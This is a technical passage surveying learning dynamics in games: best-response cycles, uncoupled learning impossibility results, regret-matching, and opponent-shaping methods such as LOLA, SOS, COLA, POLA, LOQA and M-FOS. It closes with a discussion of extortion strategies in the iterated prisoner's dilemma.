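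Biggar and Papadimitriou also prove that a cycle is stable under the continuous-time version of fictitious play if and only if it is stable under the *replicator dynamic*, in which a player uses an action more over time if its payoff is above the player's average. The replicator dynamic is the continuous-time form of the multiplicative-weights algorithm, a family that includes the Hedge rule, so stable cycles also occur outside fictitious play.

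The two-gate inspection game is a special case because its cycle has only four steps. The frequencies of play approach an equilibrium in a lasting four-step cycle, but not in longer two-player cycles. Because play continues to cycle, a guard who has chosen each gate exactly half the time may be completely predictable from one round to the next, and a raider who knows the guard's rule can win every time.

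### How common cycles are

To examine whether Shapley's game is a rare exception, Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer (2018) generated games with random payoffs in *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games*. For each game, they divided the number of moves in best-response cycles by the sum of that number and the number of pure equilibria. This share is 0 for chicken and assurance and 1 for the inspection game.

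They then ran six learning rules on 1,000 games with 20 actions per player, from 100 starting points each. The first three were fictitious play, the replicator dynamic and a simple form of reinforcement learning. The fourth and fifth were versions of *experience-weighted attraction*, a flexible rule that economists have fitted to human play, with and without random noise. The sixth was a level-2 version, in which each player forecasts the other's next adjustment and responds to the forecast. The share of cycles predicted how often each rule failed to converge, with an R-squared above 0.75 in every case (1 is a perfect fit). Convergence failures therefore persisted even when both players anticipated each other's next adjustment.

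The R-squared is for groups of games with the same cycles and equilibria, and single games are harder to predict. Fictitious play converged more often than expected from the share because it can also reach mixed equilibria. Learners that failed to converge typically behaved chaotically and didn't usually follow the best-response cycle. Pangallo and colleagues suspect that a cycle is a sign of a more complicated payoff structure.

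Cycles become common as games get larger and more competitive. With ten actions per player and a correlation of −0.7 between the two sides' payoffs, only 2.7 percent of random games have no cycle. *Cycle structure of best-response dynamics in random bimatrix games* (Karelas, Lugosi and Zhang, 2026) analyzes the cycles in five kinds of random game. When payoffs are independent or zero-sum, the expected number of cycles, counting pure equilibria as the shortest kind, grows like half the natural logarithm of the number of actions, while the length of the longest cycle grows like the square root of that number. Going from 100 actions to 10,000 roughly doubles the number of cycles but makes the longest one about ten times as long.

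Pure equilibria are far more common when agents share interests than when their interests conflict. According to formulas collected by Karelas and colleagues, a random game with ten actions in which the players receive identical payoffs has about five pure equilibria on average and no cycles. Only about one in 9,000 zero-sum games of the same size has a pure equilibrium.

The order of moves matters greatly when there are three or more players. *Best-Response Dynamics, Playing Sequences, and Convergence to Equilibrium in Random Games* (Heinrich, Jang and colleagues, 2022) compares players who take turns in a fixed rotation with players who move in random order. It proves that under a fixed rotation, the chance of reaching a pure equilibrium shrinks to zero as games grow, because the players get trapped in a loop that a change of order would break. In the paper's simulations, players moving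 in random order almost always reached a pure equilibrium if one existed, as it does in about 63 percent of large random games.

With two players, random turns give no such advantage. A player who gets two turns in a row keeps the same action on the second because its opponent hasn't moved, so the players visit the same outcomes as under strict alternation. Their chance of reaching a pure equilibrium is about √(π/m) when each has a large number *m* of actions, or roughly 18 percent for 100 actions.

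Real conflicts aren't drawn at random. People design many of the games they play, and Pangallo and colleagues leave open whether those games have fewer cycles and, if so, why.

### Rules that ignore the other side's payoffs

*Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2003) proves that no smooth, deterministic, uncoupled learning rule in continuous time reliably converges to Nash equilibrium in every game, even among games that have only one equilibrium. A rule is *uncoupled* if a player's adjustments may depend on its own payoffs and on everyone's current strategies, but not on the other players' payoffs. This is a natural restriction, since opponents' actions are much easier to observe than their payoffs. Fictitious play, best-response dynamics and the replicator dynamic are all uncoupled.

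One of Hart and Mas-Colell's proofs uses three players with two actions each. Player 1 wants to differ from player 2, who wants to differ from player 3, who wants to differ from player 1. In the only equilibrium, everyone randomizes 50/50. Suppose player 1 drifts to playing one action 55 percent of the time while the others stay at 50. In a nearby game with the same payoffs for player 1, 55 percent is player 1's part of the equilibrium. An uncoupled rule must act the same way in both games, so it has to leave player 1 at 55 percent. The same holds for the other players, so no player's rule corrects that player's own drift. The growth rates of small disturbances around the equilibrium then add up to zero, so they can't all be negative, and Hart and Mas-Colell show that at least one disturbance must grow.

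The theorem doesn't apply to families of games in which a player's own payoffs reveal enough about the other player's, such as zero-sum games and two-player potential games. So there are uncoupled rules that handle each of the three crisis games, but they are little help to an agent that doesn't know which family its game belongs to.

Recursive modeling offers a way around the theorem, because an agent that computes its opponent's best response uses the opponent's payoffs. Learners that anticipate the opponent's learning use them too. But the level-2 learners in Pangallo and colleagues' simulations also used those payoffs, and they still failed to converge in games with many cycles. *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2023) describes a game with three actions per player in which no deterministic rule that never moves players away from an equilibrium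 can converge to the equilibria from every starting point, whatever the players know. The game is unusual because its equilibria form a closed loop, which depends on ties between payoffs. In games without such ties, a convergent rule does exist, but it amounts to calculating an equilibrium first and then moving toward it, and the calculation appears to take exponential time.

Random play can also stop agents from cycling. In *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell found that players who experiment at random and remember the last two rounds can reach a pure equilibrium wherever one exists, without knowing each other's payoffs. In *On the Nonconvergence of Fictitious Play in Coordination Games*, Foster and Young found that in certain coordination games where fictitious play fails to converge, players coordinate in the long run if they gradually forget the past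 and occasionally act at random. In a standoff between armed states, however, those random actions would sometimes include an attack.

### What an average hides

Uncoupled learners can reach a weaker kind of equilibrium, called a *correlated equilibrium*. The definition uses a hypothetical mediator who draws a combination of actions from a known distribution and tells each player only its own action. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player gains by disobeying. In chicken, the mediator could toss a coin to decide which driver goes straight and which swerves. Each driver would get an average payoff of 2.5, and they would never crash.

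In *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium* (2000), Hart and Mas-Colell showed that players can use their shared history in place of the mediator. Under their rule, *regret-matching*, a player calculates its regret for each alternative action, which is how much more it would have earned by using that action every time it used its current one. It then switches to an alternative with a probability proportional to that regret. If everyone does this, the frequencies of the action combinations played approach the set of correlated equilibria with probability one.

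This guarantee is better than what fictitious play offers. The drivers who crash every eighth round would each regret going straight, because they crash every time they do. But the guarantee still allows a crash in up to one round out of 15. A driver told to go straight will obey only if the other driver also goes straight at most one time in eight. So for every crash, a correlated equilibrium must include at least seven rounds in which only the first driver goes straight and at least seven in which only the second does.

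If the first crash ends the game, even a much lower rate is alarming. At the mixed equilibrium's rate of one in 64, the drivers have a 63.5 percent chance of crashing at least once in 64 rounds. A payoff of −6 arguably understates a catastrophe badly. With a payoff of −998, the highest crash rate that a correlated equilibrium allows would fall to one in 1,999. But that limit applies only in the long run, because the theorem doesn't restrict how many crashes happen before the averages settle, and two nuclear rivals may never get past those early rounds.

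Developers could let the systems learn in simulation, where crashes are harmless, but they would then have to decide which strategy to deploy. The latest strategy may come from any point on a cycle. The average strategy is safer in a zero-sum game, but in chicken it can be disastrous. Suppose that each side's simulations settle on the coin-toss equilibrium, so that each system goes straight in half of the rounds. If the two systems later meet and play these average strategies without a shared coin, they crash in one encounter out of four.

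Averages are the right measure when there are many rounds and no single round matters much. For example, a network defender who faces thousands of minor probes a day can judge a learning rule by its average losses.

### When to expect cycling

A cycle in the payoffs doesn't always show up in behavior, because learners may react too weakly to follow it. Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, examined this with random games that have 50 moves per player. Each player keeps a running score *Q* for every move and updates it by

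Qᵢ(t + 1) = (1 − α) Qᵢ(t) + the expected payoff of move *i* against the opponent's current strategy

The agent then chooses move *i* with probability proportional to exp(βQᵢ). A larger α makes it forget faster, and a larger β makes it respond more strongly to differences in score.

Some pairs of players settled, some entered regular cycles, and others behaved chaotically. In one chaotic run, the probability of a move dropped as low as 10⁻⁷² for long stretches and then rose sharply. Payoffs changed in sudden bursts separated by quiet periods, so a long calm is weak evidence that two learners have settled. A careful opponent could learn to predict a simple cycle and exploit it. Galla and Farmer argue that when the chaos has many dimensions, no realistic amount of past data would be enough to predict it.

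Learning was most stable in zero-sum games with short memory, which seems to contradict the finding that competition leads to cycles. The likely explanation is that the cycles Pangallo and colleagues found in two-action games require players who adapt quickly. Players who react weakly settle near random choice, possibly far from any equilibrium. When interests align, learners usually settle, but *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* (2016) reports many possible resting points in such games. In the assurance game, one of these is war. The paper also reports that complex behavior becomes more likely as players are added.

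A long memory can make learners more or less stable, depending on how they use it. In fictitious play, players respond to the average of their opponent's past moves, and each new round changes that average a little less than the last. Galla and Farmer's players instead keep a running total of each move's scores, which shrinks by a fraction α each round before the new score is added. If one move keeps earning a point more than another, its lead grows toward 1/α, which is 10 points when α is 0.1 and 100 points when α is 0.01. Longer memory therefore makes these players react more sharply to small differences in score. They were least stable when memory was long and the two sides' payoffs were unrelated.

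**Synchrony** is probably the easiest condition to change. Two systems that update at the same time can keep switching together, like the drivers in chicken. If each driver revises with a probability of one-half per round, there is a one-half chance each round that exactly one of them revises, which brings them to an equilibrium after two rounds on average. Random delays don't help the guard and the raider, because they have no pair of definite choices to settle on.

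## LOLA: learning while anticipating the opponent's learning

A learner that anticipates its opponent's next adjustment can also try to influence it. The raider's adjustments depend on the guard's strategy, so the guard can choose a strategy that leads the raider to adjust in the guard's favor. Researchers call this *opponent shaping*. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) turned it into a learning rule, LOLA, in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*.

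### From the naive update to LOLA

Suppose each agent's strategy depends on a list of adjustable numbers, its parameters. These might be the probabilities of its actions or the weights of a neural network. Write θ₁ and θ₂ for the two agents' parameters, and V₁ and V₂ for their expected payoffs, which depend on both. The gradient ∇₁V₁ is the direction in which a small change in θ₁ raises V₁ fastest. A naive learner takes a step of size δ in that direction:

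θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ ∇₁V₁

This treats θ₂ as a constant. A LOLA agent instead predicts that its opponent is about to take a naive step of its own,

Δθ₂ = η ∇₂V₂

where η is the *look-ahead rate*, the size of the step it assumes. It then tries to raise V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), its payoff after the opponent has moved. If the step is small, that payoff is roughly V₁ + Δθ₂ · ∇₂V₁. Differentiating it with respect to θ₁ gives three terms:

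- **The own-payoff term**, ∇₁V₁, is the naive gradient.
- **The anticipation term**, (∇₁∇₂V₁) Δθ₂, corrects the naive gradient for where the opponent will be after its step.
- **The shaping term**, (∇₁Δθ₂) ∇₂V₁, exists because θ₁ appears in the formula for the opponent's step. It multiplies the effect of agent 1's parameters on that step by the amount agent 1 gains when the opponent's parameters move.

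Foerster and colleagues dropped the anticipation term to concentrate on shaping, so their update is

θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ [∇₁V₁ + η (∇₁∇₂V₂) ∇₂V₁]

Later versions usually restore it. In 2010, Zhang and Lesser published LookAhead, a rule that keeps anticipation but leaves out shaping. A LookAhead agent adapts to the opponent's next step as if that step were already settled, whereas a LOLA agent tries to change it.

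### The shaping term in the three crisis games

The formula is easy to apply to the crisis games if each agent's only parameter is a probability. In this example, the look-ahead rate is 0.1 and the two agents start out identical.

In the assurance game, if both sides hold with probability *p*, the own-payoff term is 3*p* − 2, which is negative when *p* is below two-thirds. Naive sides that start at 50/50 therefore drift toward war. The shaping term is η(9*p* + 3), which is always positive because a side that holds more often gives the other a reason to hold too. At 50/50 the two terms are −0.5 and +0.75, so the sides drift toward peace. Shaping lowers the tipping point from 66.7 to 43.6 percent.

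In Chicken, if both drivers go straight with probability *p*, the own-payoff term is 1 − 8*p* and the shaping term is η(64*p* + 16). With a look-ahead rate of η = 0.1, these are −3 and +4.8 at *p* = 0.5, so both drivers go straight more often. At *p* = 1 they are −7 and +8, so both keep going straight and crash every time. Each driver calculates that going straight will teach the other to swerve, but doesn't allow for the other making the same calculation. At this look-ahead rate, a difference of one percentage point between their starting probabilities is enough to prevent the crash, because one driver ends up swerving. With a look-ahead rate above 7/16, they crash from any starting point.

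In the inspection game, the shaping term for a guard who goes north with probability *g* is −8η(2*g* − 1), which always pulls the guard back toward 50/50. Naive players circle the equilibrium, but this pull damps the cycling, so LOLA players spiral into the equilibrium if their steps are small enough. Foerster and colleagues suggest that exploiting the opponent's departure from equilibrium brings an immediate gain but makes an agent easier to exploit after the opponent's next step.

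So the same rule makes peace more likely in assurance, removes the cycle in inspection and can cause a crash in chicken.

### What LOLA agents learned

The main test was the iterated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players play indefinitely and later rounds count slightly less. Each player earns −1 in a round where both cooperate and −2 where both defect. If only one defects, it earns 0 and the other earns −3. A strategy consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The agents update their strategies only between repeated games, not between rounds.

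Two naive learners learned to defect regardless of earlier moves and averaged −1.98 a round. Two LOLA agents averaged −1.06, close to the −1 of full cooperation. Their play was consistent with tit-for-tat 81 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for the naive pair. The shaping term accounts for the difference. Answering defection with defection makes defecting less profitable for the opponent, whose next learning step then moves toward cooperation, a benefit that a naive learner's gradient omits.

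With exact gradients, LOLA agents played the equilibrium in iterated matching pennies (equivalent to the inspection game) 98.8 percent of the time, while naive learners never did. When the agents had to estimate gradients from sampled games, the LOLA figures fell to 66 percent for tit-for-tat and 93 percent for the matching-pennies equilibrium. Foerster and colleagues also ran a tournament against older learning algorithms, in which LOLA earned the most in the prisoner's dilemma but finished near the middle in matching pennies, where shaping the opponent's learning could not bring about cooperation.

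The next experiment used the Coin Game, in which a red agent and a blue agent collect red and blue coins on a small grid. Picking up any coin earns one point, but if the coin is the other agent's color, that agent loses two. If both agents pick up every coin they can, they average zero points. Naive learners collected coins of both colors indiscriminately, while about 80 percent of the coins that LOLA agents picked up were their own color.

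To compute the shaping term behind these results, an agent needs the opponent's current parameters, payoffs, learning rule and approximate step size. Foerster and colleagues relaxed the first requirement by having each agent fit a model of the other's strategy to the other's observed moves. In the Coin Game, the share of own-color coins then fell to about 60 percent. The agents still needed each other's payoffs and still assumed a naive learner. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) adds that LOLA relies on higher-order derivatives, which are noisy when estimated from samples, and that it considers only the immediate effect on the opponent's learning.

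### When both agents shape

LOLA's forecast is right when the opponent is a naive learner. When two LOLA agents play each other, both forecasts are wrong because each agent predicts a naive step while the other takes a LOLA step.

Letcher, Foerster and colleagues (2018), in *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games*, built a small game to show the damage. Two riders sit on a tandem bicycle facing opposite directions and pedal with forces *x* and *y*. Their losses, which they want to make as small as possible, are

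L₁ = (x + y)² − 2x and L₂ = (x + y)² − 2y

The squared term is small when the forces cancel, and the other term rewards each rider for pedaling forward. Naive learners stop adjusting when x + y = 1, where their losses add up to zero. Every such point is a *stable fixed point*, meaning that each agent's own gradient is zero and small disturbances don't grow.

LOLA riders move away from x + y = 1 because each calculates that pedaling harder will make the other ease off. Both therefore pedal harder, and they settle at a larger sum with a higher average loss. Letcher and colleagues call this behavior "arrogant". In their experiments with a look-ahead rate of 0.1, LOLA riders averaged a loss of 4/9 each. A smaller look-ahead rate reduces the added loss, but it also slows learning because they set the learning rate to the same value.

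The same confidence benefits a LOLA rider paired with a naive one. If both learning rates and the LOLA rider's look-ahead rate are 0.1, the sum of their efforts settles at about 1.12. From then on, the LOLA rider pedals about 0.024 harder at every step and the naive rider eases off by the same amount, and this continues indefinitely.

Letcher and colleagues' remedy, Stable Opponent Shaping (SOS), multiplies the shaping term by a factor between 0 and 1 that it recalculates at every step. SOS keeps this factor small enough that the whole update never points against LookAhead's, and shrinks it toward zero as the agents' own gradients approach zero. Near a stable fixed point, SOS therefore behaves almost like LookAhead. Letcher and colleagues prove that both methods converge to such points if they start nearby and take small steps. SOS matched LOLA in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, where LookAhead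 agents mostly defected, and its losses in the Tandem game averaged zero.

It is less clear that anyone would choose SOS in a contest. Hutter (2021), in *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents*, paired the two rules in the Tandem game. Two SOS agents did better than two LOLA agents, but a LOLA agent exploited an SOS agent, and LOLA was the better choice whichever rule the other side used. The choice of learning rule is therefore a prisoner's dilemma, and Hutter expects both developers to choose LOLA unless they have an agreement.

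SOS's safeguard can also rule out a useful threat. Suppose a proposer can split $10 evenly or keep $8, and both players get nothing if the responder refuses the uneven split. A naive responder always learns to accept, because $2 is better than nothing. In Hutter's calculations, a LOLA responder sometimes learns to refuse more often, because refusals teach the proposer to be fair. An SOS responder can't learn to refuse more often because it has only one parameter, so its update must have the same sign as LookAhead's, which is always toward accepting.

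### Look-ahead in chicken

Hutter also had pairs of learners play chicken, with payoffs of 30 each if both swerve, −30 each if they crash, and, if only one swerves, 0 for that agent and 40 for the other. Every agent could respond to a prediction of what the other would do. Two naive learners always ended with one going straight and the other swerving, for an average payoff of 20. Two LOLA agents that used the exact formula, without the small-step approximation, did better at some intermediate look-ahead rates, where both swerving became the most likely outcome. With the approximation and a large look-ahead rate, both LOLA and SOS agents crashed. SOS's safeguard failed because it compares the update with LookAhead's, and at large rates a LookAhead agent also predicts that the other will swerve.

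In chicken, the driver with the longer look-ahead doesn't always win. In Hutter's experiments, where the true learning rate was 1, a LOLA agent with a look-ahead rate of 3 averaged 33 points against an agent with a rate of 1, and about 39 against agents with rates of 10 and 30. Agents with very large rates did badly because they projected the opponent's current direction of learning much further than the opponent followed it. When both agents used a rate of 3, they averaged 21, hardly more than naive learners, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma the same pair earned 29.8 out of a possible 30 for mutual cooperation. Hutter attributes the difference to each driver in chicken trying to steer the other toward a different equilibrium.

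### Level-k inside the learning rule

An obvious way to correct LOLA's false assumption is to have each agent assume that the other uses LOLA. Foerster and colleagues call this second-order LOLA, and the construction can continue to any order. In terms of losses, with *a* as both the look-ahead rate and the learning rate,

agent 1's update at order n + 1 = −a ∇₁ L₁(θ₁, θ₂ + agent 2's update at order n)

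Order 0 is the naive learner and order 1 is LOLA. This ordering is level-k reasoning about learning steps instead of actions. The level-0 anchor is an opponent that doesn't learn, so a naive learner is level 1 and a LOLA agent is level 2.

The first test of a higher order was discouraging. The table gives average payoffs per round in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, with the row agent's payoff first.

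| | Against naive | Against LOLA | Against second-order LOLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | −1.99, −1.99 | −1.54, −1.28 | −1.46, −1.46 |
| LOLA | −1.28, −1.54 | −1.04, −1.04 | −1.14, −1.17 |

A naive learner gains by switching to LOLA whichever of the three opponents it faces. But against another LOLA agent, a LOLA agent that moves up to second order earns −1.17 instead of −1.04, even though its model of the opponent is now correct. Foerster and colleagues took this as a sign that learners would have no reason to keep moving to higher orders. This evidence covers only one game and one learning rate. Foerster and colleagues also left open whether an adversary that doesn't rely on gradients could exploit LOLA.

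Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022), in *COLA*, asked what happens as the order grows without limit. If the updates and their gradients both converge, the limit is *consistent*, meaning that each agent forecasts the other's update exactly. Economists had a similar idea of an equilibrium in which each player correctly guesses how the other responds, which Calderone (2023), in *Consistent Conjectural Variations Equilibrium*, traces back to Bowley in 1924 and Frisch in 1933.

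Calculating the limit order by order takes a lot of computation, because each order needs a higher derivative, and the updates may not converge. Willi and colleagues proved that competitive gradient descent, an earlier formula by Schäfer and Anandkumar, reproduces higher orders of LookAhead, which leave out shaping. Schäfer and Anandkumar had said that it reproduced every order of LOLA, which would have avoided the order-by-order calculation.

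### The Tandem game, order by order

The Tandem game is simple enough to work out every order by hand. Both losses depend on the sum s = x + y in the same way, so at each order the two riders make the same update, which has the form

(uₙ − 1)s + bₙ

A naive rider's update is −a(2s − 2), so u₀ = 1 − 2a and b₀ = 2a. Now suppose rider 1 expects rider 2 to make the order-n update. Rider 1 then expects the sum to become uₙs + bₙ and differentiates (uₙs + bₙ)² − 2x with respect to x. The result is 2uₙ(uₙs + bₙ) − 2. Multiplying by −a gives the next order:

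uₙ₊₁ = 1 − 2a·uₙ² and bₙ₊₁ = 2a(1 − bₙuₙ)

The riders come to rest where their update is zero, at s = bₙ/(1 − uₙ). Their total loss there is 2s² − 2s. The lowest possible total is −0.5, at s = 0.5, which even naive riders miss. With a look-ahead rate of 0.1, the results are:

| Order | Resting sum x + y | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (naive) | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1 (LOLA) | 1.31 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 1.12 | 0.27 |
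| 3 | 1.19 | 0.45 |
| Infinite | 1.17 | 0.40 |

LOLA's 0.82 is slightly below twice the 4/9 that Letcher and colleagues measured, because they used the small-step approximation. As the order increases, the results alternate above and below the limit, getting closer each time. Riders of order 2 do better than LOLA riders and riders who reason to infinite order, but none of the higher orders does as well as the naive pair.

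The orders converge like this only when *a* is below 3/8. Near the limit, a small error in u is multiplied by 1 − √(1 + 8a) from one order to the next, and this factor reaches −1 at a = 3/8. Just above that point, the orders alternate between two values. With a = 0.4, high even orders approach a sum of about 0.42, with a total loss of −0.49, almost the best possible. High odd orders approach a sum of about 7.6, with a total loss of about 100. As with level-k drivers in chicken, the outcome depends on whether the number of steps is odd or even, and one more step of reasoning can make it far worse.

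Larger look-ahead rates make the pattern more complicated. The formula for u is a version of the logistic map, a standard example of how a simple rule can produce chaos. The length of the repeating pattern doubles to four orders at a = 0.625 and keeps doubling until about a = 0.70. At some rates above that, the sequence never repeats, and a tiny change in the rate eventually leads to very different updates.

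At a = 1, u stays at −1 while b roughly doubles with every order, so the order-n update differs from the next one by 2ⁿ⁺². Willi and colleagues measure inconsistency by squaring this difference and adding the two agents' results. This gives 128 for LOLA and 131,072 for the sixth order, which matches their reported figures. At this value of a, an agent's forecast of its opponent gets worse with every step of reasoning.

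### Consistent agents can still be arrogant

COLA (Consistent LOLA) avoids computing successive orders of LOLA. Willi and colleagues train two neural networks, one per agent, that take in both agents' parameters and output an update. They train the networks to minimize the mismatch between each agent's update and the best update given the other's, averaged over many randomly chosen parameters. This requires only second derivatives and can find consistent updates even where the sequence of orders diverges. In the Tandem game at a = 1, COLA reduced the mismatch to almost zero.

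Letcher had suggested that LOLA abandons stable fixed points because its view of the opponent is inconsistent. Willi and colleagues proved that consistency doesn't solve the problem. The recursion shows why in the Tandem game, where a consistent update must satisfy u = 1 − 2a·u² and b = 2a(1 − bu). The riders then rest at a sum of 1/u. They could stay at a sum of 1 only if u were 1, which requires the look-ahead rate a to be zero. Their total loss at rest is 4a, or 0.40 at a rate of 0.1, as in the last row of the table.

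Both riders now forecast each other perfectly and still lose because of it. A likely reason is that LOLA assumes the wrong timing. Letcher and colleagues point out that the opponent can't see an agent's new parameters until the next step, but LOLA calculates the opponent's current step as if it could. A consistent agent makes the same assumption, so each rider acts as though it moves first and the other responds, which can't be true of both.

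A game can also have more than one consistent solution. At a = 1, Willi and colleagues found two consistent pairs of updates for the Tandem game. With one, the riders reach a sum of 2 in a single step. With the other, the sum stays at −1 if it starts there and otherwise swings further from −1 at every step. Consistent agents built by two different developers might therefore be incompatible, though COLA's training runs tended to reach similar solutions.

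COLA does have practical advantages. In a simple zero-sum game where the losses are xy and −xy, LOLA and SOS diverge for every look-ahead rate above 1, while the consistent linear solution converges at any rate, and faster at higher rates. When the look-ahead rate was high, COLA was also the only method tested that reliably found the even split in the $10 game. In chicken, SOS and LOLA with the small-step approximation both crashed at high rates, whereas COLA, exact LOLA and higher-order LOLA swerved. Since exact LOLA swerved, the approximation was enough to cause LOLA's crash.

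In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, agents defected under every method when the look-ahead rate was low. At a high rate, COLA agents earned close to the best total payoff with a noisy strategy that resembled tit-for-tat, but their updates were noticeably inconsistent. Willi and colleagues tested COLA only on small two-player games, and COLA needs full access to the opponent's parameters and payoffs.

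### POLA and LOQA

Another weakness of LOLA appears when neural networks replace short lists of probabilities. Many different sets of weights produce exactly the same behavior but have different gradients. In *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Zhao, Grosse and colleagues (2022) set up two networks that played the iterated prisoner's dilemma identically with different weights. After one LOLA update, their strategies were very different. Even without a network, rewriting the five probabilities in different coordinates stopped LOLA from finding tit-for-tat. This is especially a problem for an agent that has to infer its opponent's parameters, because it cannot identify the real weights from behavior, however much it observes.

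Their algorithm, POLA, penalizes changes in behavior instead of parameters, and it assumes that the opponent updates in the same way. Under the ideal form of POLA, two agents that behave alike before an update also behave alike after it. That form is usually too hard to compute, so Zhao and colleagues approximate it with many small gradient steps. When strategies could depend on the whole history of play, POLA agents almost always cooperated with each other and usually defected against an opponent that always defects. LOLA agents often learned to always defect. In that test, POLA worked about as well when it had to model its opponent from observed moves. Its drawbacks are that each update requires many simulated games and that, like LOLA, it is inconsistent when it plays against itself.

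*LOQA* (Aghajohari, Duque et al., 2024) drops the calculation of the opponent's learning step and instead assumes that the opponent chooses each action *b* with a probability proportional to exp(Q₂(b)), where Q₂(b) is the total payoff the opponent can expect after taking that action. PR2 used a similar formula, but with the agent's own payoffs. Since the opponent's payoffs depend on how the agent will respond, the agent can make an action less attractive to the opponent by punishing it, and ordinary reinforcement-learning methods can estimate the effect.

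This saves a great deal of computation. On the standard three-by-three Coin Game, LOQA agents trained in two hours on one processor, while POLA took eight. They averaged 0.3 points a step with each other, compared with 0.35 for agents that always cooperate, and lost only 0.05 points a step to an agent that always defects. Retaliation takes several moves on larger grids. Every LOQA run still met the strictest standard on grids up to six by six, while no POLA run met it on any grid larger than three by three.

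Later methods shape opponents through quantities other than their parameters. *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reduces LOQA's approach to a simpler rule, and *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) extends shaping to the opponent's beliefs. These methods need less information about the opponent than LOLA does. According to *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (2026), SOS, COLA and POLA all need the opponent's payoffs and learning rule. They also need its parameters, though one version of POLA can use a model fitted to the opponent's actions instead. LOQA can work from its own estimate of the opponent's expected payoffs, but it can shape only opponents that choose actions according to those payoffs, and only in games with discrete actions.

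## Agents trained to influence other learners

LOLA and its successors need a formula, or at least an assumption, for how the opponent learns. An agent doesn't need one if it trains against learning opponents and finds out by trial and error how they respond. The opponent's whole learning process then becomes part of the agent's environment.

### Practicing on whole learning careers

Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, introduced M-FOS, which treats a long series of matches as a single game. A match here means one full run of a repeated game, such as the iterated prisoner's dilemma. Each series goes as follows:

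1. The two agents play a match with their current strategies.
2. The opponent updates its strategy by whatever learning rule it uses.
3. The M-FOS agent looks at both strategies and chooses its own strategy for the next match.
4. After 100 matches, an ordinary reinforcement-learning method or a genetic algorithm uses the agent's total payoff to improve the way it makes the choice in step 3. A new series then begins with a fresh opponent.

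M-FOS requires neither the opponent's payoffs nor a derivative of the opponent's learning rule. It also accounts for effects much further in the future than LOLA does. A strategy that lowers the agent's payoff in the first ten matches can still be worth choosing if it makes the opponent easier to exploit in the next ninety.

Training this way takes an enormous amount of practice. When Lee, Wang and colleagues reproduced M-FOS for *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (2026), they trained it on about 4.2 million series of 100 matches. No real opponent would play that many, so a developer has to simulate the opponents. The developer's choice of simulated opponents is therefore still an assumption about how the real opponent learns.

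In the smallest games, M-FOS also reads the opponent's exact strategy after each match. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) introduces SHAPER, a simplified version of M-FOS that works only from what the agent has observed. SHAPER uses a single recurrent network whose memory carries over from match to match. This memory lets the agent react to earlier moves within a match, as tit-for-tat does, and track how the opponent changes over several matches.

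Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, corrected the way such agents assign credit to their actions. In practice, learners update from a batch of B matches played in parallel. One action changes the opponent's next update by only about 1/B, but that update affects all B of the following matches. Their method, COALA-PG, therefore credits an action with the average payoff from later matches across the batch, plus the payoff from the rest of the current match divided by B. M-FOS gives the current match too much weight. With the same network and mixture of opponents, COALA-PG agents learned to cooperate with each other, while M-FOS agents ended up defecting.

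### Extortion

Against naive learners, these agents tend to learn *extortion*, a kind of strategy that Press and Dyson (2012) discovered in the iterated prisoner's dilemma. An extorter makes its own gain over mutual defection a fixed multiple of its opponent's gain, whatever the opponent does. If *P* is the payoff for mutual defection, *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the long-run average payoffs of the extorter and its opponent, and χ is the multiple, then

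*s*₁ − *P* = χ(*s*₂ − *P*), with χ greater than 1.

Compared with mutual defection, the payoffs used to test LOLA give each player 1 more for mutual cooperation, a lone defector 2 more and a lone cooperator 1 less. With these payoffs, for example, an extorter with χ = 3 can play a stingy version of tit-for-tat that always defects after the opponent defects and cooperates with probability 5/7 after the opponent cooperates.

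If the opponent cooperates in a share *y* of rounds, the extorter cooperates in 5*y*/7 of all rounds. The opponent's average gain is 2(5*y*/7) − *y*, or 3*y*/7, and the extorter's is 2*y* − 5*y*/7, or 9*y*/7. Both rise with *y*, so a learner that follows its own payoff moves toward full cooperation, while the extorter gains three times as much. The extorter must cooperate more than half as often as the opponent, because otherwise the opponent would have no reason to cooperate.

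Press and Dyson concluded that an opponent that only adapts does best by giving in to extortion, and that only an opponent with a theory of mind can do better. The iterated prisoner's dilemma then becomes an ultimatum game. In one ultimatum game, over how to split $10, a LOLA responder sometimes learned to refuse unfair offers.

Against a naive learner, M-FOS averaged −0.51 a round while the learner averaged −2.14, worse than the −2 for mutual defection. M-FOS played tit-for-tat until the learner was cooperating, then switched between extortion and defection faster than the learner could adjust. Lu and colleagues also tested M-FOS against an opponent that works out its best response to each new strategy before playing. M-FOS then averaged −0.71, which is what the χ = 3 extorter earns from an opponent that always cooperates.

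M-FOS also exploited LOLA, scoring −0.73 to LOLA's −2.09, but only when it was trained with a genetic algorithm. The version trained with reinforcement learning ended up cooperating with LOLA, scoring −1.03 to LOLA's −1.02. So the training method alone can determine whether one shaper exploits another.

Extortion can work on people too. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports laboratory games in which extortionate programs outscored generous ones when the games were long and the human players knew they faced a computer. More than half of the extortionate programs averaged more than they would have under mutual cooperation.

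Extorters do badly against each other. When two χ = 3 extorters meet, each cooperates only five-sevenths as often as the other just did, so cooperation dies out. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2012) argues that such strategies can't last long in an evolving population. Extorters that recognized each other would have an advantage, but other strategies would evolve to defeat that recognition.

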